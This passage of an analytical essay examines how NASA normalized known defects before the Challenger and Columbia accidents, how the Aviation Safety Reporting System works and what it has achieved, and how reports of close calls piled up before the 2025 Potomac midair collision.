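Vaughan calls the third cause structural secrecy. The way an organization divides its work can hide the seriousness of a problem from the people who oversee it, even if nobody conceals anything. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels, from the contractor up to headquarters, and the upper levels relied on analysis from below. After the cold flight of January 1985, the 18-page analysis that Mulloy took to a review at Marshall mentioned temperature. By the time it reached headquarters, it had been reduced to a one-page chart that omitted temperature.

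### Bad decisions, bad arithmetic or a gamble?

The Rogers Commission put more weight on the managers. It called the decision to launch flawed and judged that top officials would very probably have refused if they had known all the facts. There is good evidence that they were not told. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, testified that he had personally decided not to pass Thiokol's concerns up to the program manager, Arnold Aldrich. At 11:30 p.m. Mulloy told Aldrich that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the booster parachutes, but he did not mention the O-rings because he considered that issue resolved at his own level.

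Vaughan objects that the Commission blamed individuals for failures that came from NASA's structure. The managers responsible were transferred or retired early, but the pattern came back. If poor judgment by a few managers had been the main cause, removing them should have done much to prevent a repeat. This isn't a clean test, because NASA carried out only some of the Commission's other recommendations, but it counts against any explanation that depends on who held the jobs in 1986.

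Part of the record also conflicts with Vaughan's finding that NASA consistently followed its own procedures. NASA's problem-reporting rules required Marshall to tell the program office about launch constraints, but the Rogers Commission found that Aldrich's office did not know of this one. Both following the rules and failing to follow them helped make the deviation normal.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, criticized the officials' reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. They had claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion on the cold flight went only a third of the way to the O-ring's center, while in an experiment a ring failed only when engineers cut it all the way to the center. Feynman compared the O-ring with a bridge built to carry three times its expected load, to allow for surprises. If a beam cracks a third of the way through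 under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. The O-rings "were not designed to erode", so the depth of the erosion could not measure how safe they were.

The calculated maximum was no more reliable. Thiokol's formula assumed that erosion grew as the 0.58 power of the heat, an exponent found by fitting a line to data on a similar material. Some data points were twice the fitted value and others were half. Feynman argued that this scatter alone made erosion of twice the predicted amount quite possible. Doubling the 0.090 inches that headquarters had accepted gives 0.18 inches, nearly twice what the O-ring had survived in the original laboratory test.

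Feynman and Vaughan largely address different questions. Feynman explained why the argument was wrong, and Vaughan explains why capable engineers kept accepting it. Her account would be weaker if the argument had been sound, because there would be little to explain.

A harsher view is that managers knew the danger and gambled. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports that the Commission concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, which are two very different charges. In support of the first, NASA's own list of critical parts gave loss of the vehicle and crew as the result of a leak, and Thiokol's managers overruled engineers who were in the room with them. Feynman compared the reviews to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot does little to show that the next is safe.

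The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette works only in hindsight, because someone who plays the game knows that the next shot may kill. This is a fair point about what NASA's managers believed. But Feynman's point was that a safe first shot is little evidence that the next will be safe, and that is true even if the player wrongly thinks the gun is empty.

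Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He could not tell whether management meant this figure for its own use or for outsiders. NASA eventually lost Shuttles on 2 of 135 flights. If the managers believed their figure, they were not knowingly putting crews at high risk, and Hardy's refusal to overrule the contractor suggests that at least some of them took the risk seriously. The evidence is consistent with managers trusting a safety margin that they had strong reasons not to examine. That trust does not excuse them, because several engineers had told them in writing why the margin was false.

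### Columbia

On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off, a large piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. On February 1, as Columbia returned to Earth, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

As with O-ring damage, the accepted level of foam strikes started at zero, because the Shuttle's original requirements did not allow debris to hit the orbiter. But fragile tiles covered much of the orbiter, and NASA had planned and budgeted from the start to replace some after every flight. When foam chipped the tiles, engineers treated the damage as more of this routine repair work, and came to see foam strikes as a maintenance task that might delay the next launch rather than a threat to safety. The strikes were labeled "in-family", which the board called a strange term for something that violated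 the Shuttle's requirements. The normalization went further than it had with the O-rings, and the board found no series of worried memos like those at Thiokol.

The piece that hit Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where struts joined the orbiter to the tank. This ramp had shed foam on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. The board counted seven cases, including some that NASA had not known about, according to Spaceflight Now's compilation of the board's findings. The agency had therefore underestimated how often the ramp shed foam.

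NASA had a clear warning three months earlier, in October 2002, when a large piece of bipod foam hit one of the boosters launching the orbiter Atlantis and damaged a metal ring. Managers had classed every earlier bipod loss they knew of as an in-flight anomaly, which required a formal response, but they gave this one, the biggest hit so far, the lower status of an "action". On October 31, according to CBS News, NASA's tank specialists concluded that the risk was "no higher/no lower" than on previous flights. That was probably true, but they were comparing the next flight only with flights on which the foam had happened to miss anything vital. Managers first set the deadline for a fix after the next launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's. They were also trying to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and other repairs had already used up the spare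 time in the schedule.

Engineers noticed the strike on Columbia the day after launch and wanted pictures of the wing. Staff at the Kennedy Space Center asked the Department of Defense to take some, but program managers cancelled the request and apologized to the department because the staff had not used the proper channels. The managers told the engineers assessing the damage to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for images but did not explain how. As in 1986, managers expected engineers to prove that the flight was unsafe, but this time they also denied them the images, which were the only way to establish whether the wing was damaged.

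Without pictures, the engineers relied on a computer model called Crater. Boeing's analysts applied it to an impact 400 times outside its validated range and reported their results as incomplete and uncertain. The manager who received the results thought the analysis was rigorous, and a brief verbal summary to the mission's leaders omitted the doubts. Linda Ham, who chaired the team running the mission, repeatedly described foam as a maintenance issue. The board worked out a rescue and a repair that might have saved the crew if NASA had known about the hole in time.

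Since Challenger, NASA had moved control of the Shuttle program to headquarters, let engineers attend every level of the launch reviews and brought astronauts into management. It had also created a headquarters safety office, begun recording anomalies to track trends, and opened an internal channel for staff to report hazards. Vaughan adds that it had publicly promised to always treat the Shuttle as experimental.

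Some of these changes were incomplete and others did not last. The safety office never received the direct authority the Rogers Commission had recommended, and safety staff at NASA's centers still got their funding from the programs they oversaw. When the board asked for data on trends, NASA took surprisingly long to produce them. Congress and the White House had kept NASA's budget tight, and schedule pressure had returned. The board thought the changes had even done some harm, because the many new procedures made people confident that the system was safe.

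The board's account strongly supports Vaughan's, but she worked on its staff as a researcher and writer, and its history chapter cites her book throughout. We should therefore count it as her theory applied to a second accident, not as independent confirmation. The sequence of documents doesn't depend on her, and it shows that NASA classified the largest foam strike yet as less serious than the smaller ones before it.

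NASA removed the bipod ramps after the Columbia accident. On the next flight, in 2005, about a pound of foam came off a different ramp and missed the orbiter. According to *NASA's PAL Ramp Foam Problem a Lesson in Failure, Shuttle Chief Says* (2005), Wayne Hale, the program manager, told a conference, "we thought we understood the mechanism for foam loss."

### The anomalies that did no harm

Investigators wrote these histories because the flights ended in disaster. We rarely hear of anomalies that NASA accepted without harm, so it is hard to say how dangerous it is to accept one. The two that killed crews would be half of the total if NASA accepted four over the life of the Shuttle, but only one in two hundred if it accepted four hundred. The board reported that engineers expected many anomalies on every mission, so the total is probably large, but nobody seems to have counted.

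Feynman wondered whether investigators would have found the same inattention if a main engine had failed instead of a booster, so he looked at the engines. Turbine blades in their fuel pumps had been cracking. NASA's original rule let a part fly for half as long as two samples had run without failing, and the aviation authorities counted a crack as a failure. When cracks appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. Officials then argued that only a complete break was a failure, which let them treat the cracks as a maintenance problem.

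This is very close to what happened with the O-rings, and the final step resembles NASA's later treatment of foam. Yet all three main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, and no Shuttle was ever lost to a broken blade. Feynman conceded that the maintenance argument "may in fact be true". If an engine had exploded, the accident report would have covered the shifting rules at length. A history of accepted anomalies found after an accident is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because in an organization like NASA, investigators could have found such a history for almost any part that failed.

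Hindsight also affects how we read the record of 1985. We already know that the O-rings and the cold were what mattered, so we can skip the other problems, but Mulloy and his colleagues had to pick those two out of a long list of defects. The table of temperatures above is persuasive partly because we know which variable to put in it.

Before the Columbia accident, NASA halted launches over cracks in the metal balls of some support struts, despite the same schedule pressure and much the same managers. Production pressure alone therefore cannot explain why it kept flying despite foam strikes. The board explained that a cracked ball could clearly lead to the loss of the vehicle, whereas foam and O-ring erosion were ill-defined problems that usually did little damage. If so, an organization is most likely to normalize an anomaly when it does not know the cause and the consequences have been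 mild so far.

### Artemis

NASA has since flown a crew with another known defect. In late 2022, its Orion capsule returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon, with pieces missing from the charred layer of its heat shield. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) reports that bolts between the capsule and its service module had also melted unexpectedly. NASA modified the bolts but kept the existing heat shield for Artemis II, which carried four astronauts.

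As in 1984 and 2002, NASA decided to fly the same design again after a safe landing with damage that the designers had not predicted, but engineers first looked for the mechanism. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* explains that gas built up inside the heat shield and cracked it where the material was least permeable, while more permeable parts did not lose char in the same way. The capsule's route also contributed heavily, because it dipped into the atmosphere and rose again before descending. NASA shortened this stage of the flight from 2,300 to about 1,700 nautical miles, according to Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I* (2026).

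Artemis II launched on April 1, 2026, and landed safely on April 10. NASA (2026) reported that, on first inspection, the heat shield had lost much less char than on Artemis I, in both the number and the size of the pieces, as engineers had expected from ground tests. This is better evidence than the safe landing, because the engineers had an explanation that could have turned out wrong, and they checked it against the damage. Mulloy and his colleagues had no explanation of the O-ring erosion that could pass such a test, and they kept flying when erosion in the nozzle joint exceeded their prediction.

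It is still only one flight, and NASA planned to sample and X-ray the shield that summer. The good result also makes the decision to fly look wiser than it may have looked beforehand. Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* notes that there were concerns before the flight that the shield would not hold up. If the shield had failed, investigators would have found a known defect, a decision to fly with it, and people who had worried about it.

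## How aviation's confidential reporting system works and what it has achieved

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), based at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, collects reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else who sees something unsafe in American aviation. It was already operating in 1985, when booster managers at another NASA center were waiving their own launch constraint. It is the best-known example of *confidential reporting*, in which the people who run a system know who reported an event but remove the reporter's name and other identifying details before anyone else sees the report. NASA runs the ASRS for the FAA because the FAA first tried to run such a system itself and failed.

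### The offer pilots refused

The FAA opened its own program in the spring of 1975. According to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Corrie, 1997), it was responding to an NTSB recommendation made after the crash of TWA Flight 514. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) promised that if anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the agency would not discipline any of the people involved, except in cases of accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or willful misconduct. But the reports went to a study group at FAA headquarters, on a form with spaces for a name and signature. Reporters could tick a box to request anonymity "to the extent permitted by law."

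Few pilots, if any, took up the offer. Linda Connell, a later director of ASRS, told a pilots' association that the program had received no reports after six months, according to AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality*. A few may have arrived, since Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, says that reports increased about tenfold under NASA, which implies that the earlier number was above zero.

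The FAA writes aviation rules and can fine pilots or suspend the certificates they need to fly, so pilots who reported their own mistakes to the agency risked punishment. The FAA also had a poor record of keeping promises of immunity. In 1968 it started a program for reporting near-collisions that included immunity, but it revoked the immunity after about a year. Reports fell sharply, and by 1971 the agency had given up on the program. Eisenbraun adds that many people in aviation believed the agency had manipulated or left out data they had given it for a study of near-collisions.

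The pilots' union told the FAA that if it wanted a reporting system, someone else would have to receive the reports. NASA had no power to punish anyone, and its researchers at Ames were already studying human error in aviation. The FAA agreed to fund the system and kept its offer of immunity, while NASA agreed to receive the reports and remove the names. The main aviation organizations recommended the system to their members after winning changes that kept airline names and the make and model of aircraft out of NASA's database. NASA left out the aircraft type until 1995, which must have made the data less useful to anyone looking for a faulty design.

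The system opened on April 15, 1976, and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976). The immunity was almost the same as in 1975, so it cannot explain the difference in reporting. NASA, rather than the FAA, now read the reports, it made a much firmer promise to keep names confidential, and pilots' organizations vouched for the arrangement. These changes came together, so we cannot tell which mattered most.

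### What immunity covers

In March 1979, FAA head Langhorne Bond announced that he would abolish the waiver but keep reports confidential. He said that over 1976 and 1977 the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots, while the agency had completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond considered this an abuse, though it was a good way to learn about near-misses. He also doubted that losing the program would matter, because the FAA's regional directors had told him that it had produced no significant information they did not already have.

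Pilots, controllers and business aviation groups objected, as did Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA. He replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had lapsed because the FAA had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed, and that another 40% involved deficiencies in the FAA's equipment or procedures.

The two sides compromised, and new terms took effect on July 1, 1979. Until then, one report had protected everyone involved and ended the FAA's investigation. From then on, a report protected only the person who filed it, and the FAA could finish investigating. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives the current version. The agency may still find that a violation occurred, but it will impose neither a civil penalty nor a certificate suspension if the reporter meets four conditions:

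- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competency.
- The FAA has not found the person to have committed a violation in the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she became aware of it or should have.

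If a pilot misreads an altitude and descends 500 feet too far, a controller may tell the FAA. If the pilot filed a report with NASA on the ninth day after the error and can produce the receipt, the FAA can record a violation but cannot impose a fine or a suspension. That violation removes the protection if the pilot makes a similar mistake three years later. Pilots can file as many reports as they like, but if the FAA repeatedly finds violations, the waiver will protect them from penalties only about once in five years. Air traffic controllers have a separate arrangement.

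The waiver matters only when the FAA learns of an event from a source other than the NASA report. A federal regulation, also from 1979, forbids the agency to use the report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. Reynard, who directed the system when he wrote *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, considered this ban essential but thought a reporting system might conceivably succeed without the waiver.

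The history mostly supports him. The 1975 program had a broad waiver and failed. The NASA system lost much of its waiver in 1979 and still grew, from about 400 reports a month in its early days to about 32,000 a year by 1997. The near-collision program did collapse when the FAA withdrew immunity, but the FAA itself ran that program, so immunity was probably most of the protection pilots had.

### One captain's report

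About 42% of reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) have nothing to do with infractions, according to AOPA. One such report, which Connell (2017) uses as an example in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, came from an Airbus captain who had just parked at the gate of an international airport when a warning of smoke in the rear cargo hold appeared. Following procedure, the crew released extinguishing agent into the hold and ordered an evacuation. An insecticide spray had set off the alarm. The treatment was routine, but nobody had told the crew about it.

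A report like this takes about half an hour to write. It includes an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details, and NASA stamps the strip with the date and time. Two analysts read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They first look for anything the system cannot protect. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the NTSB and the FAA, both with the reporter's name attached. The analysts also match the report with any others about the same event, such as one from the first officer.

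An analyst who spots a hazard can flag the report at any stage. According to NASA (2013), a coordinator then reviews the report, staff search the database for similar events, and an expert may telephone the reporter. In the captain's case, the expert might ask who normally tells crews that a hold has been sprayed. If the hazard looks serious, NASA sends an alert to an organization with the authority to fix it. Urgent alerts are called Alert Bulletins and less urgent ones For Your Information notices. Staff also discuss some alerts with the FAA in a monthly teleconference.

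The analyst then removes everything that could identify the reporter, the airline or anyone else involved, and replaces many airport names with "Airport ZZZ". NASA returns the identification strip to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy. After that, NASA could not name the reporter even under a court order, but it also cannot contact them with further questions.

Next, analysts code the event in standard categories so that others can search for it. Reynard says they also record "recovery" factors, meaning whatever kept the incident from becoming an accident. Those factors would distinguish the pilot near Dulles who questioned the clearance from the United crew, who were lucky.

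After a final check, the report enters a public database and staff destroy the original. According to AOPA, only about 7% of reports reached the online database as of 2018, though some kinds, including near-collisions in the air and losses of control, always receive full coding. Limited funding may be part of the reason. Connell told AOPA that funding had been flat since 1997, and the number of reports almost tripled over the next twenty years.

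Nobody at NASA checks whether a report is true. The system's mandate forbids analysts to contact other people to verify it, and a call to the airline could easily reveal who wrote it.

### What the reports have changed

By its fiftieth anniversary in April 2026, the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports.

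One of the system's early successes involved an incident that closely resembled the crash that led to its creation. On a dark night in the 1970s, a pilot approaching Las Vegas received clearance to descend to 3,500 feet, and then a heading. Worried about the terrain, the pilot had to ask at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. After landing, the pilot was told that avoiding the ground had been the pilot's responsibility. The pilot's report was the second of its kind from Las Vegas. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure. Eisenbraun describes a similar case in Tucson, where a controller directed a pilot at 3,500 feet toward a 3,699-foot mountain, and the FAA again took corrective action.

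A later fix involved a solar power plant in the California desert whose mirrors were blinding pilots. The FAA had approved the plant, but after reports and a NASA alert, the operators eventually repositioned the mirrors and complaints declined. Many changes are smaller. In 2023, after an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles International Airport, the airport said it would repaint, enlarge and move an "X" that marked a closed stretch of pavement.

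NASA also credits the system with "considerable" input into the 1981 sterile cockpit rule, which bars airline crews from nonessential conversation and tasks during critical stages of flight. The reports' effect is harder to judge here because a national rule has many supporters. Reynard observes that people often asked for the system's data when a safety improvement was close to acceptance and needed a little more support.

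The replies to alerts give a more systematic picture. Connell reports that NASA issued 2,100 alerts from 2007 to 2016 and received 887 responses, which break down as follows:

| What the recipient told NASA | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Took action because of the alert | 21% |
| Began action because of the alert but had not finished | 12% |
| Had begun action before the alert arrived | 15% |
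| Disputed the facts | 21% |
| Had too little information to act | 13% |
| Agreed with the alert but saw no problem | 7% |
| Other | 11% |

So recipients credited the alert with prompting some action in about 290 responses, or roughly 30 a year. Even if each response concerned a different alert, they cover only about one alert in seven. The true share could be higher, because some recipients may have fixed the problem without replying.

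The system used to get more replies. In its first quarter, recipients answered 108 of 130 alerts and were taking action on 70. The early alerts may have concerned more obvious problems, or the FAA may have paid more attention to a new program. The later figures also reflect a drawback of confidentiality, which is that NASA cannot investigate a report before passing it on. This helps explain why a third of the replies disputed the facts or asked for more information than NASA could give.

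NASA has no power to order a repair. After the alert, any action depends on the FAA, an airport, an airline or a manufacturer. Hazards can persist even after a disaster. Daleo (2026) reports in *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National* that hazards behind the January 2025 midair collision near Washington have persisted.

### Programs inside airlines

United's 1974 program showed that pilots would report to their employer if they did not fear punishment. British Airways later built a larger system with its pilots' union, which Duke (2001) describes in *A Long-Standing, Successful Aviation Safety Reporting System* as a model for American airlines. In the American version, the Aviation Safety Action Program, an airline, its pilots' union and the FAA sign an agreement. Pilots report to the company, and the FAA grants them limited immunity, which means it will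 not penalize a reported breach except in stated cases.

An airline can use a report in ways NASA cannot, because it knows its own routes, aircraft and training. For example, it can see that a mistake keeps happening on one approach and change the briefing for that approach. Pilots may also tell their airline about small local problems they would not bother to report to a national system.

Most reported events would otherwise remain unknown. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a shared reporting program for charter and business operators. According to *Air Charter Safety Foundation Releases 2026 ASAP Mid-Year Review* (2026), the program had 760 reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 703 were "sole-source", meaning the only evidence came from the person who reported. The other 57 mainly concerned events that had already come to official attention, such as declared emergencies.

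FAA's *ASRS* also describes weaknesses in company programs. Fear of lawsuits can distort an internal investigation, and a company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad. The most serious weakness is that what one airline learns may never reach the others, as happened with United's warning in 1974.

The remedy was to send copies to NASA. By 2010, 149 action programs at 59 airlines were doing so, according to NASA (2010). In 2025, NASA's *Supporting Statement* estimated that airlines would forward about 107,100 of the year's 126,000 aviation reports, or 85%. The national system now depends mostly on reports that pilots first file with their employers. Railroads, hospitals and fire services have built systems on the same model, and others have proposed doing so for AI.

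### Why a count of reports does not measure danger

It is tempting to treat the number of reports as a gauge of how dangerous flying is. But that number depends on three things: how many flights there are, how often something goes wrong on a flight, and how often the people involved report it. If we write these as N, p and q, the expected number of reports is

N × p × q

NASA sees only the total number of reports. Air traffic records give a good estimate of the number of flights, but nobody knows how many events went unreported, so there is no way to separate how often events happen from how often people report them.

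Suppose pilots make a million flights in a year, descend too early on 1 in 1,000 of them, and report one in ten of those events, for a total of 100 reports. The next year, better charts cut the error rate in half, and airlines persuade pilots to report three events in ten. The number of reports rises to 150, although early descents have halved. If pilots had instead lost trust in the system, the number of reports could have fallen while flying became more dangerous.

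Each of these factors changes. The number of reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The willingness to report can change even more. In the system's first three years, controllers sent about 44% of its reports, or close to 200 a month. In February 2001 they sent 52 of 3,065, according to NASA's *Half a Million Incident Reports Later* (2001). One month is a small sample, but controllers are unlikely to have been seeing only a quarter as many problems in busier skies. *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) found that controllers began sending far more reports once they had an action program of their own.

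People who run reporting programs face the same ambiguity. The charter operators' reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that the season, safer flying and better training could explain the decline, but so could a drop in participation. Recorded violations also fell, from six to none, which is mildly encouraging. But if most violations are known only because pilots report them, fewer reports would also mean fewer recorded violations.

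The proportions of different types of report are no more reliable than the total number. Pilots have a stronger reason to file within ten days if their error appeared on a controller's screen, as an altitude error can, than if nobody could have seen it, so altitude errors probably make up a larger share of reports than of actual mistakes. Memory also distorts the details. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. It advises against using the reports to determine trends or distributions, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

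Identifying a hazard does not require knowing any of these rates. If one pilot reports that a controller's instructions led toward a mountain, the FAA can check a map without knowing how many other pilots received the same instructions and did not report them. NASA received two reports about the Las Vegas procedure, but the number of reports did not affect how dangerous the procedure was.

More complete counts can also mislead, as the nuclear precursors showed. The FAA's total of runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission, fell slightly in 2025, but the most serious ones rose by 44% (Ryan, 2026, *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*).

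### How much credit the system deserves

Flying on American airlines has become much safer since 1976, but the evidence does not show how much of the improvement is due to the reporting system. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* attributes the industry's safety to technology, operating practices, regulation and the professionalism of its workforce. Reporting may have contributed to several of these, but so did many other things. In 2016, NASA described ASRS as one of 185 sources of information that the FAA and the industry used to monitor risk.

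Comparing accident rates before and after 1976 would not show whether the reporting system reduced accidents. The cockpit alarms and radar alerts that also followed the Dulles crash would have reduced crashes into mountains even if no pilot had filed a report. Comparing countries might help a little, since they adopted similar systems at different times, from Britain in 1982 to South Africa in 2013, but their airlines were also buying safer aircraft over the same period.

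Early evaluators of the system disagreed, and they had interests at stake. Bond, who reported that the FAA had learned nothing important from the system, wanted to weaken it. The advisory subcommittee that found it had "impressively" met its goals represented its users. But even the subcommittee conceded in 1979 that the system had not yet caused significant changes in the organizations that run American aviation. When NASA invited public comments in 2025, it received 640 and described the support as overwhelming. One commenter called the system probably the most important advance in aviation safety since seat belts. But people who value a system are the most likely to write in, and their enthusiasm isn't evidence of how many crashes it has prevented.

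Reynard admitted that "it is impossible to document a non-event" but thought it reasonable to assert that the system had prevented accidents and saved lives. In one case, controllers at Las Vegas stopped sending aircraft below the safe altitude at night after two pilots reported it. Nobody can know whether an aircraft would otherwise have hit a mountain, or whether the FAA would have found the problem in time without NASA. But across fifty years and thousands of alerts, at least one of the repairs has very likely prevented a crash.

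The system is cheap enough to be worth keeping even if it deserves only a small share of the credit for safer flying. NASA puts the contract for processing aviation reports at about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report. Preventing a single airliner crash in fifty years would justify that cost.

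## When reports accumulate and nothing changes

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. American aviation had been collecting confidential reports for almost 49 years, and several reporting systems held accounts of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near this airport. Controllers in the airport's tower had proposed moving the helicopter route, but it stayed where it was.

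### Seventy-five feet

The helicopter was following Route 4, which ran along the river's east bank and passed under the path of airplanes landing on runway 33. The maximum altitude there was 200 feet. According to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at that height over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal glide path, and closer if it strayed over the water. The Army's standard allowed pilots to be off their target altitude by up to 100 feet, so a crew could meet the standard and still lose all 75 feet of separation.

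Helicopters rarely met airplanes landing on runway 33, because it took only about 4% of the airport's arrivals, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. When they did, controllers often told the helicopter to wait until the airplane had landed, although no written procedure required it. Several Army pilots assumed that the altitude limit kept them clear of the airplanes. One pilot, who said a conflict had "never even crossed his mind," had flown the route about 200 times and met traffic for runway 33 on fewer than ten of those flights.

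On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, although the tower had enough staff to divide the work. Until 2023, supervisors had to log when and why they combined the two jobs. The NTSB thought that dropping this rule had probably made it normal to combine them without weighing the risk.

The controller asked the jet to switch to runway 33 and told the helicopter crew where the jet was. The crew said they had it in sight and asked for *visual separation*, in which a pilot takes responsibility for watching another aircraft and staying clear of it. Five airplanes were approaching from the south in the dark, so the crew may have been looking at the wrong one. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked again whether they could see the jet, and they said yes. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

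Visual separation had worked so often at this airport that controllers expected it to work, and every safe pass strengthened that expectation. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, explains that this expectation makes it harder for a busy controller to notice when a pilot is not staying clear.

### What 15,214 encounters means

The preliminary report counted 15,214 encounters between helicopters and commercial airplanes near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. In each, the two aircraft were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these encounters, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

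Most of the 15,214 encounters were probably not near-misses. A nautical mile is about 6,000 feet, and the radar data do not show whether a helicopter pilot was watching the airplane and passing it as agreed. The FAA defines a near midair collision as a gap of less than 500 feet, or a crew's report that a collision hazard existed. A separate radar analysis that came closer to this definition found 348 encounters within 500 feet between January 2018 and February 2025, all involving helicopters on Route 4 or the adjoining Route 1.

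The 85 closest encounters in the first count all ended safely, but this is weak evidence that the risk was low. By the rule of three, 85 safe passes are compatible with a collision risk of up to about 3.5% per pass. The airport had about 26 such passes a year, so the record alone could not rule out nearly one collision a year, although the actual rate could have been lower.

Nobody had counted close encounters before the crash, although the FAA had the radar tracks to do so. It had also not used them to check whether helicopters stayed below the maximum altitude. When it finally checked, it found that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights along the northern part of Route 4 in the 13 months up to the collision had gone above the limit at least once.

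On Route 4, flying too high became normal without anyone deciding to accept it, because neither the Army nor the FAA was measuring it. NASA's engineers, by contrast, measured the damage to the Shuttle's O-rings after each flight, argued about it and formally accepted it.

### Who held the reports

Pilots and controllers, on the other hand, had been filing reports for decades. The NTSB found these close calls near the airport:

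| Where people reported | Period | Close calls | Who could see the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' safety programs | 2020–2024 | 85 | Airlines and an industry-wide analysis program |
| Controllers' voluntary program | 2011–2023 | 26 | The FAA's air traffic arm and the same program |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 2013–2024 | 90 | The FAA's air traffic arm and the same program |
| FAA near-collision database | 1987–2021 | 30, including some without a known helicopter | The public, until 2021 |
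| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | 1988–2024 | 33 | The public |
| Army near-miss system | 2019–2025 | 0 | The Army |

The 85 pilot reports and the 85 closest radar encounters are separate counts that happen to match, and some events may appear in more than one system. Even so, the NTSB concluded that people had reported more than one close call a month in the four years before the crash. Some reports mentioned runway 33, helicopters above their maximum altitude, or one controller doing both jobs. In April 2024, a pilot whose collision alarm had gone off because of a helicopter filed a report with NASA's system asking for better separation from helicopters along the river.

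These reports were easy to miss among the others. The 85 from airline pilots were among 16,116 concerning this airport, and the 90 mandatory reports were among 172,518. PSA, the airline that operated the jet, reviewed its own pilots' reports but could not see the radar data. The pilots' and controllers' unions helped review reports, and neither had identified an increased risk of collision at the airport.

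Military helicopters made about 79% of the flights on the helicopter routes near the airport, but the Army had no near-miss reports from the area. Fear of punishment does not seem to explain this, since investigators found that the units were generally nonpunitive and pilots said they were comfortable raising concerns. Protection from punishment was the main lesson of aviation's early reporting programs, but it did not produce reports here.

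Only the FAA's air traffic arm could have assembled most of the evidence. It had an automated tool that searched radar data for risky encounters and sent them to reviewers. The tool flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and the reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. According to the NTSB, the reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Two aircraft can pass dangerously close while both crews follow the rules, so this kind of review tends to clear the events that reveal a badly designed route.

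### The proposals

In May 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided near where the 2025 accident happened. Controllers in the tower formed a working group on helicopters in response. The group formally proposed moving the dangerous part of Route 4 east, over a highway and away from the approach to runway 33.

Former members told investigators that the proposal went to the tower's manager and that they never learned of a formal response. One recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or "continuity of government operations". The members raised the idea again in later years. The NTSB could not obtain any document recording the requests or the answers, so this account depends on the members' memories.

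In 2022 the group made a more modest proposal, to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart so that pilots would be more alert there. It based the proposal on encounters that the automated tool had flagged. One hotspot was the place where Route 4 crossed the approach to runway 33. The FAA's charting office turned the proposal down because hotspots referred to movements on the ground and were not in the specification for that type of chart. The FAA did adopt another part of the same package, changes to helicopter zone boundaries that the group had drawn up in response to noise complaints.

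This was a poor reason to reject a safety warning, but probably a correct reading of the specification. The charting office controlled what symbols could appear on a chart. Reducing the risk of collision on Route 4 was, on paper, the job of the regional directors who approved helicopter routes and had to review every chart each year. The FAA could not produce a record of any such review for the Washington chart.

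### What the final report concluded

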